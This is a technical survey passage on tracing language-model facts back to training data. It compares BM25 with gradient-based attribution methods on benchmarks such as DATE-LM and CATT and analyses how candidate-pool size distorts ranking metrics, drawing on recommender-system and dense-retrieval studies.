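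Wikipedia also lacks many of the distractors found on the web. On C4, TrackStar sometimes ranked repetitive pages and advertisements above passages that state the fact. A method that does well on Wikipedia could therefore still fail on web pages like these.

LMEnt's models are also small, with at most one billion parameters. TrackStar's rankings on Wikipedia sentences were better with an eight-billion-parameter model than with a 154-million-parameter one. LMEnt's models have no later training stages, whereas OLMo 2 Instruct was trained on further data that may contain the fact being traced.

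Adding web text to the LMEnt corpus would address some of these problems. The web has no equivalent of Wikipedia's hyperlinks, but Gottesman and colleagues found that entity linking alone works reasonably well. Annotating Wikipedia took five days on eight H100 processors. At the same speed, a web sample of the same size would take another five days, but annotating all of OLMo 2's pretraining data would take about 1.2 million H100 hours.

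## DATE-LM and CATT: small pools in which the wording is controlled

Even in a corpus as small as LMEnt's Wikipedia, facts differ in many ways at once, such as how many passages state them and how those passages are worded. Any of these differences could explain a gradient method's low score. In a pool of a few thousand artificial texts, researchers can change one property, fine-tune the model again and see whether the ranking of methods changes. This is the best argument for small pools, and the benchmarks DATE-LM and CATT both rely on it.

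### Swapped answers in DATE-LM

BM25 does well on FTRACE, where queries share names with their supporting passages. *DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tests how much this shared wording matters by running the same methods on FTRACE data and on a second set designed to have less overlap.

The FTRACE pool has 6,708 texts. Jiao and colleagues took 285 facts with ten supporting texts each, some of which must support more than one fact, and added 5,000 irrelevant texts. Because their models predict text from left to right, Jiao and colleagues rewrote each sentence that had a blank as an instruction to fill in the blank.

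The second pool has 5,473 short prompts with answers. In half of the training examples for each of 20 answers, such as "Italy", a different answer replaces the original. In one example, caciocavallo, an Italian cheese, was therefore created in Canada. After fine-tuning, a model completed "Pietro Ferrero's life ended in" with "Canada" instead of "Italy". The methods then had to trace this wrong answer to the examples in which "Canada" had replaced "Italy". These examples need not mention Ferrero, so a search for his name doesn't help.

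The table gives the MRR of BM25 and of the cosine between gradients.

| Model | FTRACE data: BM25 | FTRACE data: gradient cosine | Swapped answers: BM25 | Swapped answers: gradient cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 0.680 | 0.350 | 0.771 | 0.836 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.797 | 0.265 | 0.683 | 0.839 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.850 | 0.465 | 0.826 | 0.970 |

The order of the two methods reversed for all three models because gradient cosine's MRR rose by about 0.5 on each. Jiao and colleagues attribute the reversal to the loss of wording overlap, which should mainly hurt BM25. But BM25's MRR hardly fell on average, and for Pythia-1B it rose.

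BM25 probably still had some words to match. The replaced answer occurs in the supporting examples, so BM25 could find them by matching "Canada" if the search query included it. Phrases such as "life ended in" may also recur.

The Pythia-1B result is weak on its own. The model gave the replaced answer to only about 9% of some 275 held-out prompts, so its scores seem to come from about 25 queries, and a gap of 0.065 could be due to chance. Llama 3.1 8B gave the replaced answer to about 120 prompts, and its gap is twice as large.

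Several other things changed along with the wording:

- On FTRACE data, a supporting text states the fact in the query. On the second set, it states a different fact with the same replaced answer.
- Each query on the second set has about 60 supporting texts on average instead of ten, which makes a high MRR easier for every method.
- The training examples and queries on the second set are all short prompts of the same kind. FTRACE's sentences have blanks in different places, and Chen and colleagues argued that this makes their gradients hard to compare.
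- A model could have learned the replaced answers only in fine-tuning. It may have known many of the FTRACE facts already, which would weaken their gradients.

The test therefore shows that BM25's lead on FTRACE depends on how the benchmark is built, but it does not show that wording alone explains the lead. A cleaner experiment would keep FTRACE's texts and labels and replace only the names in the queries with aliases.

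Jiao and colleagues also deleted the ten highest-ranked examples for each entity and retrained the models. Llama 3.1 8B still gave the replaced answer to 27% of the queries when the examples were ranked by BM25, but to only 1% when they were ranked by gradient cosine. For Pythia-1B, the figures were 18% and 13%.

Gradient methods also did better in this test on the FTRACE data, although BM25 has the higher MRR there. Pythia-1B got 37% of the answers right after deletion of the texts chosen by LESS, which takes the cosine between compressed gradients, and 49% after deletion of those chosen by BM25. *TRAK* had found the same mismatch between labels and retraining. However, Jiao and colleagues do not report results for a control model retrained on the full data, so part of each drop in accuracy may be due to chance.

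### Invented facts in CATT

*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, from October 2026, introduced CATT to vary the properties of a pool more systematically. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, an open model with four billion parameters, on two kinds of facts that could not have appeared in its earlier training data.

The first kind concerns invented functions that each return one fixed value. For example, function f7 returns v7 for every number. The researchers added both names to the model's vocabulary as new tokens. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, described each function in documents of 109 to 170 words, in genres such as tutorials, test files and cheat sheets. Every query has the form "The output of f7(67) is", and the documents never contain the phrase "the output of" or any of the numbers used in the queries.

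The second kind is a sorting rule. For example, one rule sends a suitcase to the "Birch" queue if it has a red strap and to the "Cedar" queue otherwise. The documents state the rule and list eight worked cases. The query asks about a valise with a combination of properties that no document contains, so the model has to apply the rule.

With these materials, the researchers varied three things:

- the number of documents that state each fact, from 1 to 50;
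- whether the pool contains distractors worded like the query;
- the number of facts, which was 25, 50 or 100.

A distractor for the f7 query might read "The output of g7(23) is v7". It copies the query's wording and ends with the right answer but describes another function. The researchers added one distractor for every document about a function. They made none for the sorting rules, because each rule uses its own set of properties and a close imitation would be hard to write.

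With 50 facts, the pools range from 50 to 5,000 documents. If *N* documents state a fact, recall@*N* is the share of them that a method ranks in its top *N*. A random ranking would score 0.02, or 0.01 with distractors.

### The effect of more documents per fact

The next table gives recall@*N* for 50 invented functions without distractors. EK-FAC is the inverse-Hessian method that Anders and colleagues used on OLMo.

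| Method | 1 document per fact | 5 | 10 | 30 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRAK, 4,000 numbers per gradient | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| TRAK, 126,976 numbers per gradient | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| EK-FAC | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.37 | 0.45 |
| Gradient cosine | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| BM25 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

TRAK's recall falls from about 0.9 to below 0.1 as the number of documents per fact rises from 1 to 50. The version that keeps more of each gradient still finds half of the documents when there are 50 per fact, so compression accounts for much of the fall.

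Two other things changed as the number of documents increased. The pool grew from 50 documents to 2,500, and the model trained on each document fewer times. To keep the length of training constant, the researchers trained it 200 times on a single document, but only four times on each of 50 documents. Adding unrelated documents to the smaller pools would show how much of the fall comes from pool size, and repeating the test with a fixed number of repetitions per document would show how much comes from the reduced repetition.

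BM25 finds every document because each function's name occurs only in the documents and queries about that function. CATT changes the phrasing around the name but keeps the name, and names were also the main reason BM25 succeeded on FTRACE. On the sorting rules, the query uses a new word for the object but keeps the same properties, such as "red strap", so BM25 still scores 1.00. No gradient method in its usual form scores above 0.32 on these rules.

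### What the distractors change

With distractors in the pool, TRAK's recall drops to almost zero for any number of documents per fact. EK-FAC's average falls from 0.59 to 0.06. BM25 drops only slightly, from 1.00 with one document per fact to 0.89 with fifty.

TRAK fails because of its confidence factor, which is one minus the average probability that the model gives to a text's tokens. The model had almost memorised the documents about functions, so their factor was 0.007 to 0.009. It predicted the distractors less well, so their factor was 0.17 to 0.20. TRAK therefore gave the distractors about 20 to 30 times as much weight, and the researchers found that this ranked a distractor first for every query.

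EK-FAC loses recall mostly because the distractors are short, rather than because they resemble the query. A distractor has about 12 tokens and a normal document about 250, and the standard score divides by the number of tokens, which favours short texts. When the researchers added up the token scores without dividing, EK-FAC's average recall rose from 0.06 to 0.44.

*DataDignity* (Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier, 2026) uses distractors that avoid this problem. Its benchmark, FakeWiki, has 3,537 invented encyclopedia articles. Each distractor keeps an article's topic, names and much of its wording, but deletes or changes the facts that the questions are about, so searching for names can't distinguish the article from the distractor. On plain questions, the best of eleven text-search methods placed a valid source in its top ten 56% of the time, and a ranker trained partly on such distractors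 did so 77% of the time. The study did not include BM25 or any gradient method, so it doesn't show which of these would do better.

### The effect of more facts

The researchers conclude that the number of facts matters much less than the number of documents per fact. With ten documents per fact, the recall of a plain gradient dot product stayed between 0.12 and 0.13 as the number of facts rose from 25 to 100. With distractors, every gradient method in its usual form stayed at or below 0.10.

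TRAK and EK-FAC are exceptions. As facts were added, TRAK's recall halved from 0.32 to 0.16, and EK-FAC's fell from 0.67 with 50 facts to 0.22 with 100. The comparison is also uneven, because the number of facts increased fourfold while the number of documents per fact increased fiftyfold. For TRAK, quadrupling the facts had about the same proportional effect as going from one document per fact to five. With one document per fact, though, adding facts did not lower its recall.

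### Evidence in a few tokens

The poor scores of gradient methods are odd, because the documents clearly state the facts and the model has learned them. To find the cause, the researchers split each document's score into the contributions of its tokens:

$$\mathcal{I}(z,q) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} s_t(z,q)$$

Here *T* is the number of tokens and *s*<sub>t</sub> is the score from the gradient at token *t*. Only a few tokens in a description of f7 express the fact, mainly those that give the value v7. The rest are headings, code, example numbers and ordinary prose. Each adds a small positive or negative amount to the sum, and together these amounts can outweigh the contributions of the few useful tokens. The researchers call this dilution. For documents of equal length, not dividing by *T* would not help, because the irrelevant tokens would still be in the sum.

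Their first fix is to average only the ten highest token scores in each document. On the invented functions, this alone raised EK-FAC's recall from 0.59 to 0.89, but it raised the plain dot product's recall only from 0.07 to 0.12. The tokens that carry the fact were often not among the ten highest, because the usual loss gives them almost no gradient.

### Why the usual loss hides the answer

The second repair is to compute gradients from the negative log-odds instead of the usual cross-entropy loss, −log *p*. The model's training does not change.

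Before choosing a token, the network gives every token *i* in its vocabulary a raw score *a*<sub>i</sub>, and its probability is proportional to *e* raised to that score. If *y* is the correct token, the two losses are:

$$L_{\text{CE}} = -\log p_y = -a_y + \log\sum_{i} e^{a_i}$$

$$L_{\text{odds}} = -\log\frac{p_y}{1-p_y} = -a_y + \log\sum_{i\neq y} e^{a_i}$$

The two losses differ only in whether the sum includes the correct token. The cross-entropy slope with respect to that token's raw score is *p*<sub>y</sub> − 1, as in the saturation problem on FTRACE, but the log-odds slope is always −1. For any other token *i*, the slopes are *p*<sub>i</sub> and *p*<sub>i</sub>/(1 − *p*<sub>y</sub>). Each cross-entropy slope therefore equals the corresponding log-odds slope times 1 − *p*<sub>y</sub>. The parameters affect either loss only through the raw scores, so the same factor relates the gradients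 with respect to the parameters. Chang and colleagues used this relation to correct TRAK. The cross-entropy gradient vanishes as *p*<sub>y</sub> approaches 1, but the log-odds gradient with respect to the raw scores always has a length between 1 and √2. The log-odds gradient with respect to the parameters can still be small if changing them hardly moves the raw scores, but the model's confidence no longer shrinks it.

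Suppose a document states the fact in a token that the model predicts with 99% probability, and this token has a log-odds score of 10. Its cross-entropy score is only 0.1. An irrelevant document contains a token with a probability of 20% and a log-odds score of 1, which gives a cross-entropy score of 0.8. If nothing else affects the ranking, cross-entropy puts the irrelevant document first, while log-odds puts the right one first.

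In CATT, saturation therefore weakens the gradients of the training texts. TracIn had an average recall of only 0.21 on the invented functions, even with eight checkpoints, the earliest of which might have helped because the model was less confident then. The first checkpoint came an eighth of the way through training, which may already have been too late to avoid saturation.

The researchers combined the two repairs, with these average recalls:

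| Method | Loss | Tokens used | Functions | Functions with distractors | Sorting rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient dot product | cross-entropy | all | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| | cross-entropy | top 10 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| | log-odds | all | 0.99 | 0.05 | 0.22 |
| | log-odds | top 10 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.31 |
| EK-FAC | cross-entropy | all | 0.59 | 0.06 | 0.19 |
| | cross-entropy | top 10 | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.35 |
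| | log-odds | all | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.48 |
| | log-odds | top 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| BM25 | none | whole words | 1.00 | 0.96 | 1.00 |

Across six gradient methods, the two changes together raised recall, averaged over all tasks, by 35 to 72 percentage points. The dot product, the simplest method, gained the most.

The scores of individual tokens support the diagnosis. With log-odds on the invented functions, the value token was among a document's ten highest-scoring positions 5 to 11 times as often as expected by chance, compared with about the chance rate or less with cross-entropy. For one sorting rule, switching to log-odds moved a supporting document from 1,499th to 12th out of 1,500.

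The sorting rules remain hard to trace even after both repairs. They all share the same two answers, so a document about fruit can also push the model towards "Birch". The evidence is spread over more tokens, and the best number of tokens to keep was larger than ten. Someone tracing facts in an unlabelled corpus would have no scores for choosing that number.

TrackStar is another exception. With both repairs, it reached 0.96 on the plain functions but only 0.13 with distractors. The researchers suspect that its scaling to unit length favours short texts, but they did not test this. They also ran it without the query matrix or the optimizer correction that Chang and colleagues used.

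### Why log-odds gradients failed on a larger pool

CATT's gradient methods improved when the researchers removed the factor 1 − *p* for each token, which appears to contradict TRAK's results on 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences. TRAK already uses log-odds gradients, which omit this factor, and its near-zero MRR improved when Chang and colleagues restored it.

The difference comes from which tokens the model predicts confidently. In CATT, the model was trained on the documents up to 200 times and memorised them, so it is confident about the tokens that state the fact. In ordinary text, a model is mostly confident about tokens that carry no fact, such as word endings, and the factor helps by suppressing them.

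TRAK's confidence factors differ greatly between the two settings. Chang and colleagues report values between 0.6 and 1.0, so their model gave the tokens of a Wikipedia sentence an average probability of at most 40%. CATT's values of 0.007 to 0.009 mean an average probability above 99%.

Chang and colleagues also scored every token in a sentence. In CATT, keeping only the top ten tokens removes most of the predictable but irrelevant ones that log-odds would bring in. Which loss works better therefore depends on how well the model has memorised the text and on which tokens are counted. For whole passages, Chang and colleagues tried several alternatives and found that ordinary loss gradients worked best. Nobody seems to have tested log-odds with the top ten tokens on a pool of that size.

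Such a test would take a lot of computing resources, because TrackStar's index stores one gradient per passage and the repair requires a score for every token. With about 440 tokens per passage, storing one gradient per token would expand the index of C4 from 87 terabytes to about 38,000 terabytes. Scoring each text as it is read would avoid storing the gradients. In CATT, computing token scores made the methods 15% to 150% slower.

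### The FTRACE removal test again

*CATT* repeated *TRAK*'s removal-and-retrain test on FTRACE-TREx to see whether the log-odds repair works on facts that were not invented. It again fine-tuned mT5-small and chose 50 facts that the model had learned. Each method ranked all 1.56 million training examples.

The researchers corrected two weaknesses of the original test. Every method now removed the same number of examples, up to 11,522, the number the labels list for the 50 facts. The researchers also measured each fall from the results of models retrained on the full data, rather than from 100%. They averaged over eight retrained models for the gradient methods and had three for BM25 and the labels.

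The table gives the results for the largest removal, with all answer tokens counted. Falls in accuracy are in percentage points.

| Ranking used for removal | Fall on the 50 facts | Fall on other facts with the same relations | Share of labelled examples removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRAK, original | 8 | 4 | 13% |
| TRAK, log-odds | 40 | 12 | 24% |
| EK-FAC, cross-entropy | 30 | 11 | 17% |
| EK-FAC, log-odds | 44 | 15 | 27% |
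| Gradient dot product, cross-entropy | 7 | 3 | 8% |
| Gradient dot product, log-odds | 22 | 8 | 17% |
| BM25 | 15 | 2 | 76% |
| Labelled examples | 9 | 1 | 100% |

Log-odds improved all three gradient methods. For TRAK, the only change was removing the confidence factor, which increased the fall in accuracy from 8 points to 40. The original version of TRAK did worse than in 2023, probably because the researchers used one model instead of averaging over ten.

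Keeping only the top ten tokens made little difference here. FTRACE answers are short, and the researchers had already excluded the formatting tokens around them, so there was less irrelevant text to dilute the score.

The third column helps show whether TRAK finds the sources of particular facts or texts that teach a general skill, which the 2023 test left open. With log-odds, removing the texts TRAK selected lowered accuracy by 40 points on the chosen facts and by 12 on other facts with the same relations. Accuracy on facts with other relations changed by at most four points. Most of the drop was therefore specific to the chosen facts, but some of the removed texts also taught the model how to answer a whole type of question.

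As in 2023, removing the texts that state the facts lowered accuracy only a little. It fell by 9 points without the labelled examples and by 15 without the texts BM25 selected.

### What invented facts leave out

In CATT, a fact about f7 can come only from the documents about f7. Facts in pretraining data are harder to isolate. Sindlinger and colleagues retrained a small model on Wikipedia after deleting every sentence that named both entities of a fact, and sentences that named only one of them if that entity was not too common. The original model had learned about 660 of the 3,221 facts they tested. The retrained model still got about 400 of those right, so labels based on shared names had missed much of what the model used.

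CATT's heavy fine-tuning also lowered the model's accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, from 49.5% to between 19.7% and 33.9%, depending on the task. A model that has just been trained 20 times on the same few hundred documents may store facts differently from one trained on billions of pages where each fact appears only in passing.

The pools in these tests are all smaller than a pretraining corpus. Those in DATE-LM and CATT have at most 10,000 texts, and the one in the FTRACE rerun has 1.56 million fine-tuning examples. EK-FAC, the most accurate gradient method after the repairs, took about 7.7 hours on an A100 GPU for every 1,000 CATT documents, including the token scores. At that rate, C4's 365 million passages would take about 2.8 million GPU hours, without allowing for their greater length.

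## How the size of the pool changes scores and rankings

With both repairs, EK-FAC found nearly every document about CATT's invented functions in pools of up to 5,000 texts. Whether it would do as well among the 365 million passages of C4 depends on how often an unrelated text outranks a supporting one.

### How rank grows with the pool

Suppose that a fraction *p* of all possible distractors would outrank a query's best supporting passage. In a pool with *M* random distractors, about *pM* of them rank above the passage, so its expected rank is:

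$$\mathbb{E}[\text{rank}] = 1 + pM$$

The expected MRR is somewhat higher than one divided by the expected rank, because some random pools happen to contain few of the harmful distractors. Rendle (2019), in *Evaluation Metrics for Item Recommendation under Sampling*, derives the exact value for sampling with replacement:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{\text{rank}}\right] = \frac{1-(1-p)^{M+1}}{p\,(M+1)}$$

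In a hypothetical comparison, Method A has *p* = 0.00001 on every query, while Method B is perfect on half of the queries and has *p* = 0.1 on the other half.

| Random distractors | MRR of method A | MRR of method B |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1.00 | 0.52 |
| 10,000 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| 100,000 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| 1 million | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 19.6 million | 0.005 | 0.50 |

With 300 distractors, A's score is almost perfect and B's is mediocre. With 19.6 million, A ranks its supporting passage about 197th on every query, while B still ranks one first on half of them. B overtakes A on MRR at about 160,000 distractors. If recall@10 is the share of queries with a supporting passage in the top ten, B overtakes A on that metric only at about 970,000.

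A method's score on a small pool depends mostly on how many queries it gets badly wrong, while its score on a huge pool depends on how many it gets almost perfectly right. If one method has a lower *p* than another on every query, random distractors can't reverse their expected order.

This kind of reversal is possible for BM25 and TrackStar. On the 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences, BM25 put a supporting sentence in the top ten for 77% of queries and TrackStar for 50%. Chang and colleagues retrieved only the top ten, so the ranks of the supporting sentences for the other queries are unknown. If *p* on those queries were 0.0001 for TrackStar and 0.05 for BM25, TrackStar would score 0.99 with 300 random distractors and BM25 would score 0.79, although BM25 scores 0.23 higher on the full set.

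A larger pool may reverse the ranking of two gradient methods. On FTRACE's small pools, TRAK scored 0.42 and a plain dot product of gradients scored 0.09. On the 19.6 million sentences, TRAK scored 0.001 and the dot product scored 0.064. The models, the queries and the details of both methods also differed, so pool size may not be the only cause.

The formulas assume that only the number of distractors grows, but a larger corpus such as C4 usually has more supporting passages too. If a method ranked texts at random, the first of *S* supporting passages would have an expected rank of 1 + *M*/(*S* + 1). Increasing both the distractors and the supporting passages twentyfold would then leave that rank roughly the same.

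### Reversals in tests of recommender systems

Researchers who test recommender systems faced this problem before FTRACE existed. A typical test hides one item a user chose, such as a film, and checks how high the system ranks it. Ranking a whole catalogue is slow, so many studies rank the hidden item against about 100 random ones.

Rendle gives an invented example with three recommenders, five users and a catalogue of 10,000 items. The last column is an average over 1,000 random samples.

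| Ranks of the hidden item for the five users | MRR, full catalogue | MRR, 99 random items |
|---|---|---|
| 100, 100, 100, 100, 100 | 0.010 | 0.630 |
| 40, 40, 8437, 9266, 4482 | 0.010 | 0.336 |
| 212, 2, 743, 5342, 1548 | 0.101 | 0.325 |

The recommender that ranked one item second is ten times better than the others on the full catalogue but the worst on the sample. It is still last with about 200 random items, and first with about 500. With a single random item, the expected MRR is 1 − *p*/2 averaged over users, where *p* is the probability that the random item outranks the relevant one, so the one good result barely raises the average.

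Krichene and Rendle (2020), in *On Sampled Metrics for Item Recommendation*, found such a reversal with real recommenders. They hid the last film that each of 6,040 MovieLens users had rated and ranked it with three systems. The system based on matrix factorisation had the worst MRR when the film was ranked against the full catalogue, but the best when it was ranked against 100 random films. The system that was best on the full catalogue put the hidden film in the top ten most often, but it also ranked the film near the bottom for over 1,600 users, much like method B.

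The scores varied little between repeats of the test with new random films, because sampling distorted them in the same way each time. A small standard deviation across random pools therefore does not show that the score is close to the score on the full set.

Small candidate pools can greatly distort scores and rankings. In *Widespread Flaws in Offline Evaluation of Recommender Systems*, Hidasi and Czapp (2023) compared two models on an online shop's 172,756 products. One model ranked the right product first 49.5% more often than the other on the full catalogue, but 1.6% less often against 100 random products. They also calculate that an item at rank 14,878 of 100,000 has over a 90% chance of reaching the top 20 among 100 random items.

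Most pairs of systems keep their order when the pool is small. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Alternative Experimental Settings for Evaluating Top-N Item Recommendation Algorithms*, ranked eight recommenders on 23 categories of Amazon products. When they used 100 random items instead of the full catalogue, about two of the 28 possible pairs changed order on average. Pools of 300 therefore have some value for comparing tracing methods, but the catalogues in these tests are far smaller than a pretraining corpus.

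### What corrections can recover

Krichene and Rendle also tried to correct the sampled scores. Their simplest correction scales up the rank before calculating the score. If a passage has rank *r* among *M* random distractors, its estimated rank among all *N* distractors is:

$$\hat{r} = 1 + \frac{N\,(r-1)}{M}$$

When 300 distractors are sampled from 19.6 million, the correction changes a sampled rank of 2 to about 65,000 but leaves a rank of 1 unchanged. Method A ranks its passage first in 99.7% of such pools, so its corrected MRR is still 0.997, almost 200 times its true score. Method B's corrected MRR of 0.50 is accurate, but A still appears better.

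A more elaborate correction assigns a new score to each sampled rank, chosen to balance the average error against the variation between samples. On MovieLens, one version ranked the matrix factorisation system correctly against its closest rival with fewer than 60 random films, while the uncorrected scores needed more than 1,000, or about a third of the catalogue. The same version ranked each pair of systems correctly in more than 90 of 100 repeats on every measure, except for the two best systems on MRR.

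These corrections have much less information to use in fact tracing, because the sample is a far smaller share of the full set. A sample of 100 films covered about 3% of the MovieLens catalogue, while 300 sentences are 0.0015% of the Wikipedia set. A correction can use only the ranks within the sample, and passages ranked 1st and 197th in the full set would both come first in nearly every sample.

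Li, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Reliable Item Sampling for Recommendation Evaluation*, call this the "blind spot" of sampling. They keep doubling a user's sample until some item outranks the hidden item or the sample reaches a ceiling. On data from Pinterest, their method identified the best of five recommenders in 68 to 84 of 100 repeats, depending on the measure, compared with 52 to 74 for fixed samples, so it still often chose the wrong one. It used only about 260 to 310 items per user on average.

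In fact tracing, repeatedly doubling the candidate pool would require the most scoring for the queries that a method handles best. If a supporting passage truly ranks first, no distractor would outrank it and stop the process. Starting from 300 sentences, the pool would cover all 19.6 million after 16 doublings. Li and colleagues suggest capping the pool at 10% to 15% of the items, which here means two to three million sentences.

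Hidasi and Czapp recommend testing fewer users instead and ranking the full catalogue for each. In fact tracing, this would mean searching the full corpus with fewer queries. This avoids the distortion, and with 200 random queries the standard error of the MRR is at most 0.035. Using fewer queries would have saved Akyürek and colleagues computation, because their method repeated the work for every query. It saves much less for TrackStar, which has to compute the gradients of all the training texts whether there are 200 queries or 5,000.

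### The choice of distractors

All of the above assumes random distractors, but Akyürek and colleagues chose most of FTRACE's. Each pool has BM25's top 100, 100 texts with the same answer as the query and 100 random texts. Let *p*<sub>b</sub>, *p*<sub>a</sub> and *p*<sub>r</sub> be the fractions of each kind that outrank the supporting passage. Ignoring the overlap between the three sets, the expected rank in the pool is:

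$$1 + 100\,p_b + 100\,p_a + 100\,p_r$$

BM25's top 100 is still 100 texts on the full set, but there are many more texts with the same answer and many more random texts. Suppose a gradient method has *p*<sub>b</sub> = 0.02, *p*<sub>a</sub> = 0.01 and *p*<sub>r</sub> = 0.0001. Its expected rank in the pool is about 4, of which the random texts contribute only 0.01. If the full set has 5,000 texts with the same answer and 1.5 million others, the expected rank is 203, of which the other texts contribute 150.

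Those rare texts could be long passages with large gradients, which filled the top results when Chang and colleagues ran the plain dot product on C4. If one text in 10,000 is such a passage, a set of 100 random texts has only about a 1% chance of including any. Sharing words or an answer with the query doesn't make a text much more likely to have a large gradient, so FTRACE's chosen distractors don't make up for the absence of these passages.

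A small pool can make an essential correction look unnecessary. On FTRACE with fine-tuning checkpoints, dropping the scaling to unit length lowered TracIn's MRR by only about 3 points out of 100, which is within the variation between samples. On C4, the MRR fell from 0.252 to 0.003 without the scaling. The problem did show up on FTRACE with pretraining checkpoints, where dropping the scaling lowered TracIn's MRR by 33 points.

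A fairer pool would include every method's own top results from the full set, as FTRACE's pools do for BM25. The score is then nearly exact for any method *m* whose top *k* texts are in the pool:

$$0 \;\le\; \text{MRR}_{\text{pool}}(m) - \text{MRR}_{\text{full}}(m) \;<\; \frac{1}{k+1}$$

With the top 100 results included, the error is less than 0.01, so researchers could add another method's top results later and keep the earlier scores.

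The drawback is that finding a gradient method's top 100 texts requires scoring every text in the full set, the computation that Akyürek and colleagues used small pools to avoid. Once researchers have the top 100, they no longer need the pool, because they can compute the MRR just as accurately from that list.

An approach that needs less storage is to search the full set with a reduced version of the method and add its top results to the pool as difficult distractors. With 1,024 numbers per gradient instead of 65,536, an index of the 19.6 million sentences would shrink from 5.1 terabytes to about 80 gigabytes. The search would still need a gradient for every sentence, and the full version's score would no longer be exact. Adding the longest texts in the corpus would take almost no computation and would include some of the texts that the plain dot product wrongly ranks highly.

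Difficult distractors can make a comparison worse if they are difficult for only some of the methods. Zhao and colleagues tried sampling popular products more often, since recommenders tend to rank them high. With 100 sampled items, the order of the eight recommenders by recall had a rank correlation of 0.62 with their order on the full catalogue, compared with 0.80 when the items were random. Hidasi and Czapp found popular items harder to outrank than random ones, but still too easy to give the true rank. Even the 100 items most similar to the hidden one were not consistently hard to outrank, and finding them took at least as much computation as ranking the full catalogue.

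### Dense vectors in larger indexes

Search engines are a closer comparison, because researchers can also use them to test BM25 against dense search, which compares embeddings as Gecko does. *The Curse of Dense Low-Dimensional Information Retrieval for Large Index Sizes* (Reimers and Gurevych, 2020) measured how the accuracy of both methods changes as an index grows.

They used 6,980 real Bing questions and MS MARCO, a collection of 8.8 million web passages. The index started with only the relevant passages, and they added random ones in steps. They trained some embedding models to tell the right passage from random ones, and others to also reject a "hard negative", a wrong passage that a word search had returned. The table gives MRR multiplied by 100, where a question scores zero if the right passage ranks below tenth.

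| Method | 10,000 passages | 100,000 | 1 million | 8.8 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 79.93 | 63.88 | 40.14 | 17.56 |
| 128 numbers per vector, random negatives | 87.50 | 68.63 | 39.76 | 15.71 |
| 768 numbers, random negatives | 88.99 | 71.06 | 42.24 | 17.34 |
| 128 numbers, hard negatives | 90.32 | 77.92 | 54.45 | 27.34 |
| 768 numbers, hard negatives | 91.48 | 79.42 | 56.05 | 28.55 |

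The models trained only with random negatives beat BM25 by eight to nine points on the smallest index but lost their lead on the largest. There, the models with shorter vectors trailed BM25 by 1.85 points, and those with longer vectors trailed by only 0.22, which could easily be chance.

The models trained with hard negatives kept their lead over BM25. With vectors of 768 numbers, the lead was 11.55 points at 10,000 passages, 15.91 at one million and 10.99 at 8.8 million. Reimers and Gurevych describe this gap as closing because they divide the dense model's error, one minus its MRR, by BM25's. That ratio rose from 42.5% to 86.7%, but it rises even when both scores fall by the same number of points. The finding that dense search loses accuracy faster than BM25 therefore depends on how the dense model is trained and how the gap is measured.

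Some of the added passages may also answer the question, since MS MARCO usually labels only one passage as relevant. To rule this out, Reimers and Gurevych filled an index with strings of random letters. BM25 never ranked a random string above the relevant passage. The 768-dimensional model trained with random negatives ranked at least one above it for 2.13% of questions with 100,000 strings in the index, and for 8.52% with 100 million.

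The slow rise from 2.13% to 8.52% implies that the errors are concentrated on a small group of vulnerable questions. If every question had the same chance of being beaten by a random string, the figure for 100 million strings would be almost 100%. Such differences between questions allow two methods to swap ranks as a pool grows.

*When More Documents Hurt RAG* (Subedi, Abdelaty and Sheshappanavar, 2026) found a steep decline in a much smaller collection. The researchers added documents to an index of state transport manuals and reports while keeping 32 questions and their source documents fixed. As the index grew from 54 to 1,128 documents, the share of top-ten results from the right documents fell from 76% to 28%, and recall fell from 0.975 to 0.750. The experiment didn't include BM25 alone, so it doesn't show whether scores would have fallen less with word search.

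### How far this applies to compressed gradients

TrackStar also compares vectors of fixed length by their cosine, so the geometry is similar. Reimers and Gurevych prove that a random vector is less likely to outrank the right one when the vectors have more dimensions. For random directions in *d* dimensions, the standard deviation of the cosine is:

$$\sigma = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}}$$

The cosine between two random vectors with TrackStar's 65,536 dimensions has a standard deviation of about 0.004. The highest cosine would average about 0.011 among 300 random vectors and only about 0.021 among 19.6 million. If the gradients of unrelated texts pointed in random directions, a supporting passage with a cosine of 0.05 would therefore score well above all of them in either pool. With 768 dimensions, the highest cosines would average about 0.10 and 0.20.

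Unlike random vectors, real gradients share directions that reflect a prompt's template, a common answer or repeated phrases, and TrackStar's correction matrix only partly suppresses these. Embeddings also cluster in a small part of the space, which is why Reimers and Gurevych found far more errors than their formula predicts. The effect of pool size on both kinds of vector therefore depends on more than the number of dimensions.

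An important difference is that an embedding model can learn from hard negatives, while TrackStar uses gradients from the model that researchers want to trace. In the MS MARCO test, training on hard negatives helped more than adding dimensions. Random projection can at best preserve the scores from TrackStar's full gradients, so more dimensions would reduce the compression error but not the mistakes that the full gradients would make anyway. Chang and colleagues expect fact tracing to need many dimensions because the facts concern so many different people, places and things.

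The random-string test would be easy to repeat with gradients, since it needs only one gradient per string, and 100,000 strings would be enough for a first comparison. Random letters are very improbable text, so their loss gradients should be large, and the plain dot product might rank them high for many queries. Scaling the gradients to unit length should help with this.

A single search of a full corpus could also replace many tests on smaller pools. Researchers would need to save the rank of the first supporting passage for every query, even when it is far below the top ten. Rendle's formula would then give the expected MRR for a random pool of any smaller size, without computing another gradient. Applying it to BM25 and TrackStar on the 19.6 million sentences would show whether their ranking reverses, and at what pool size.
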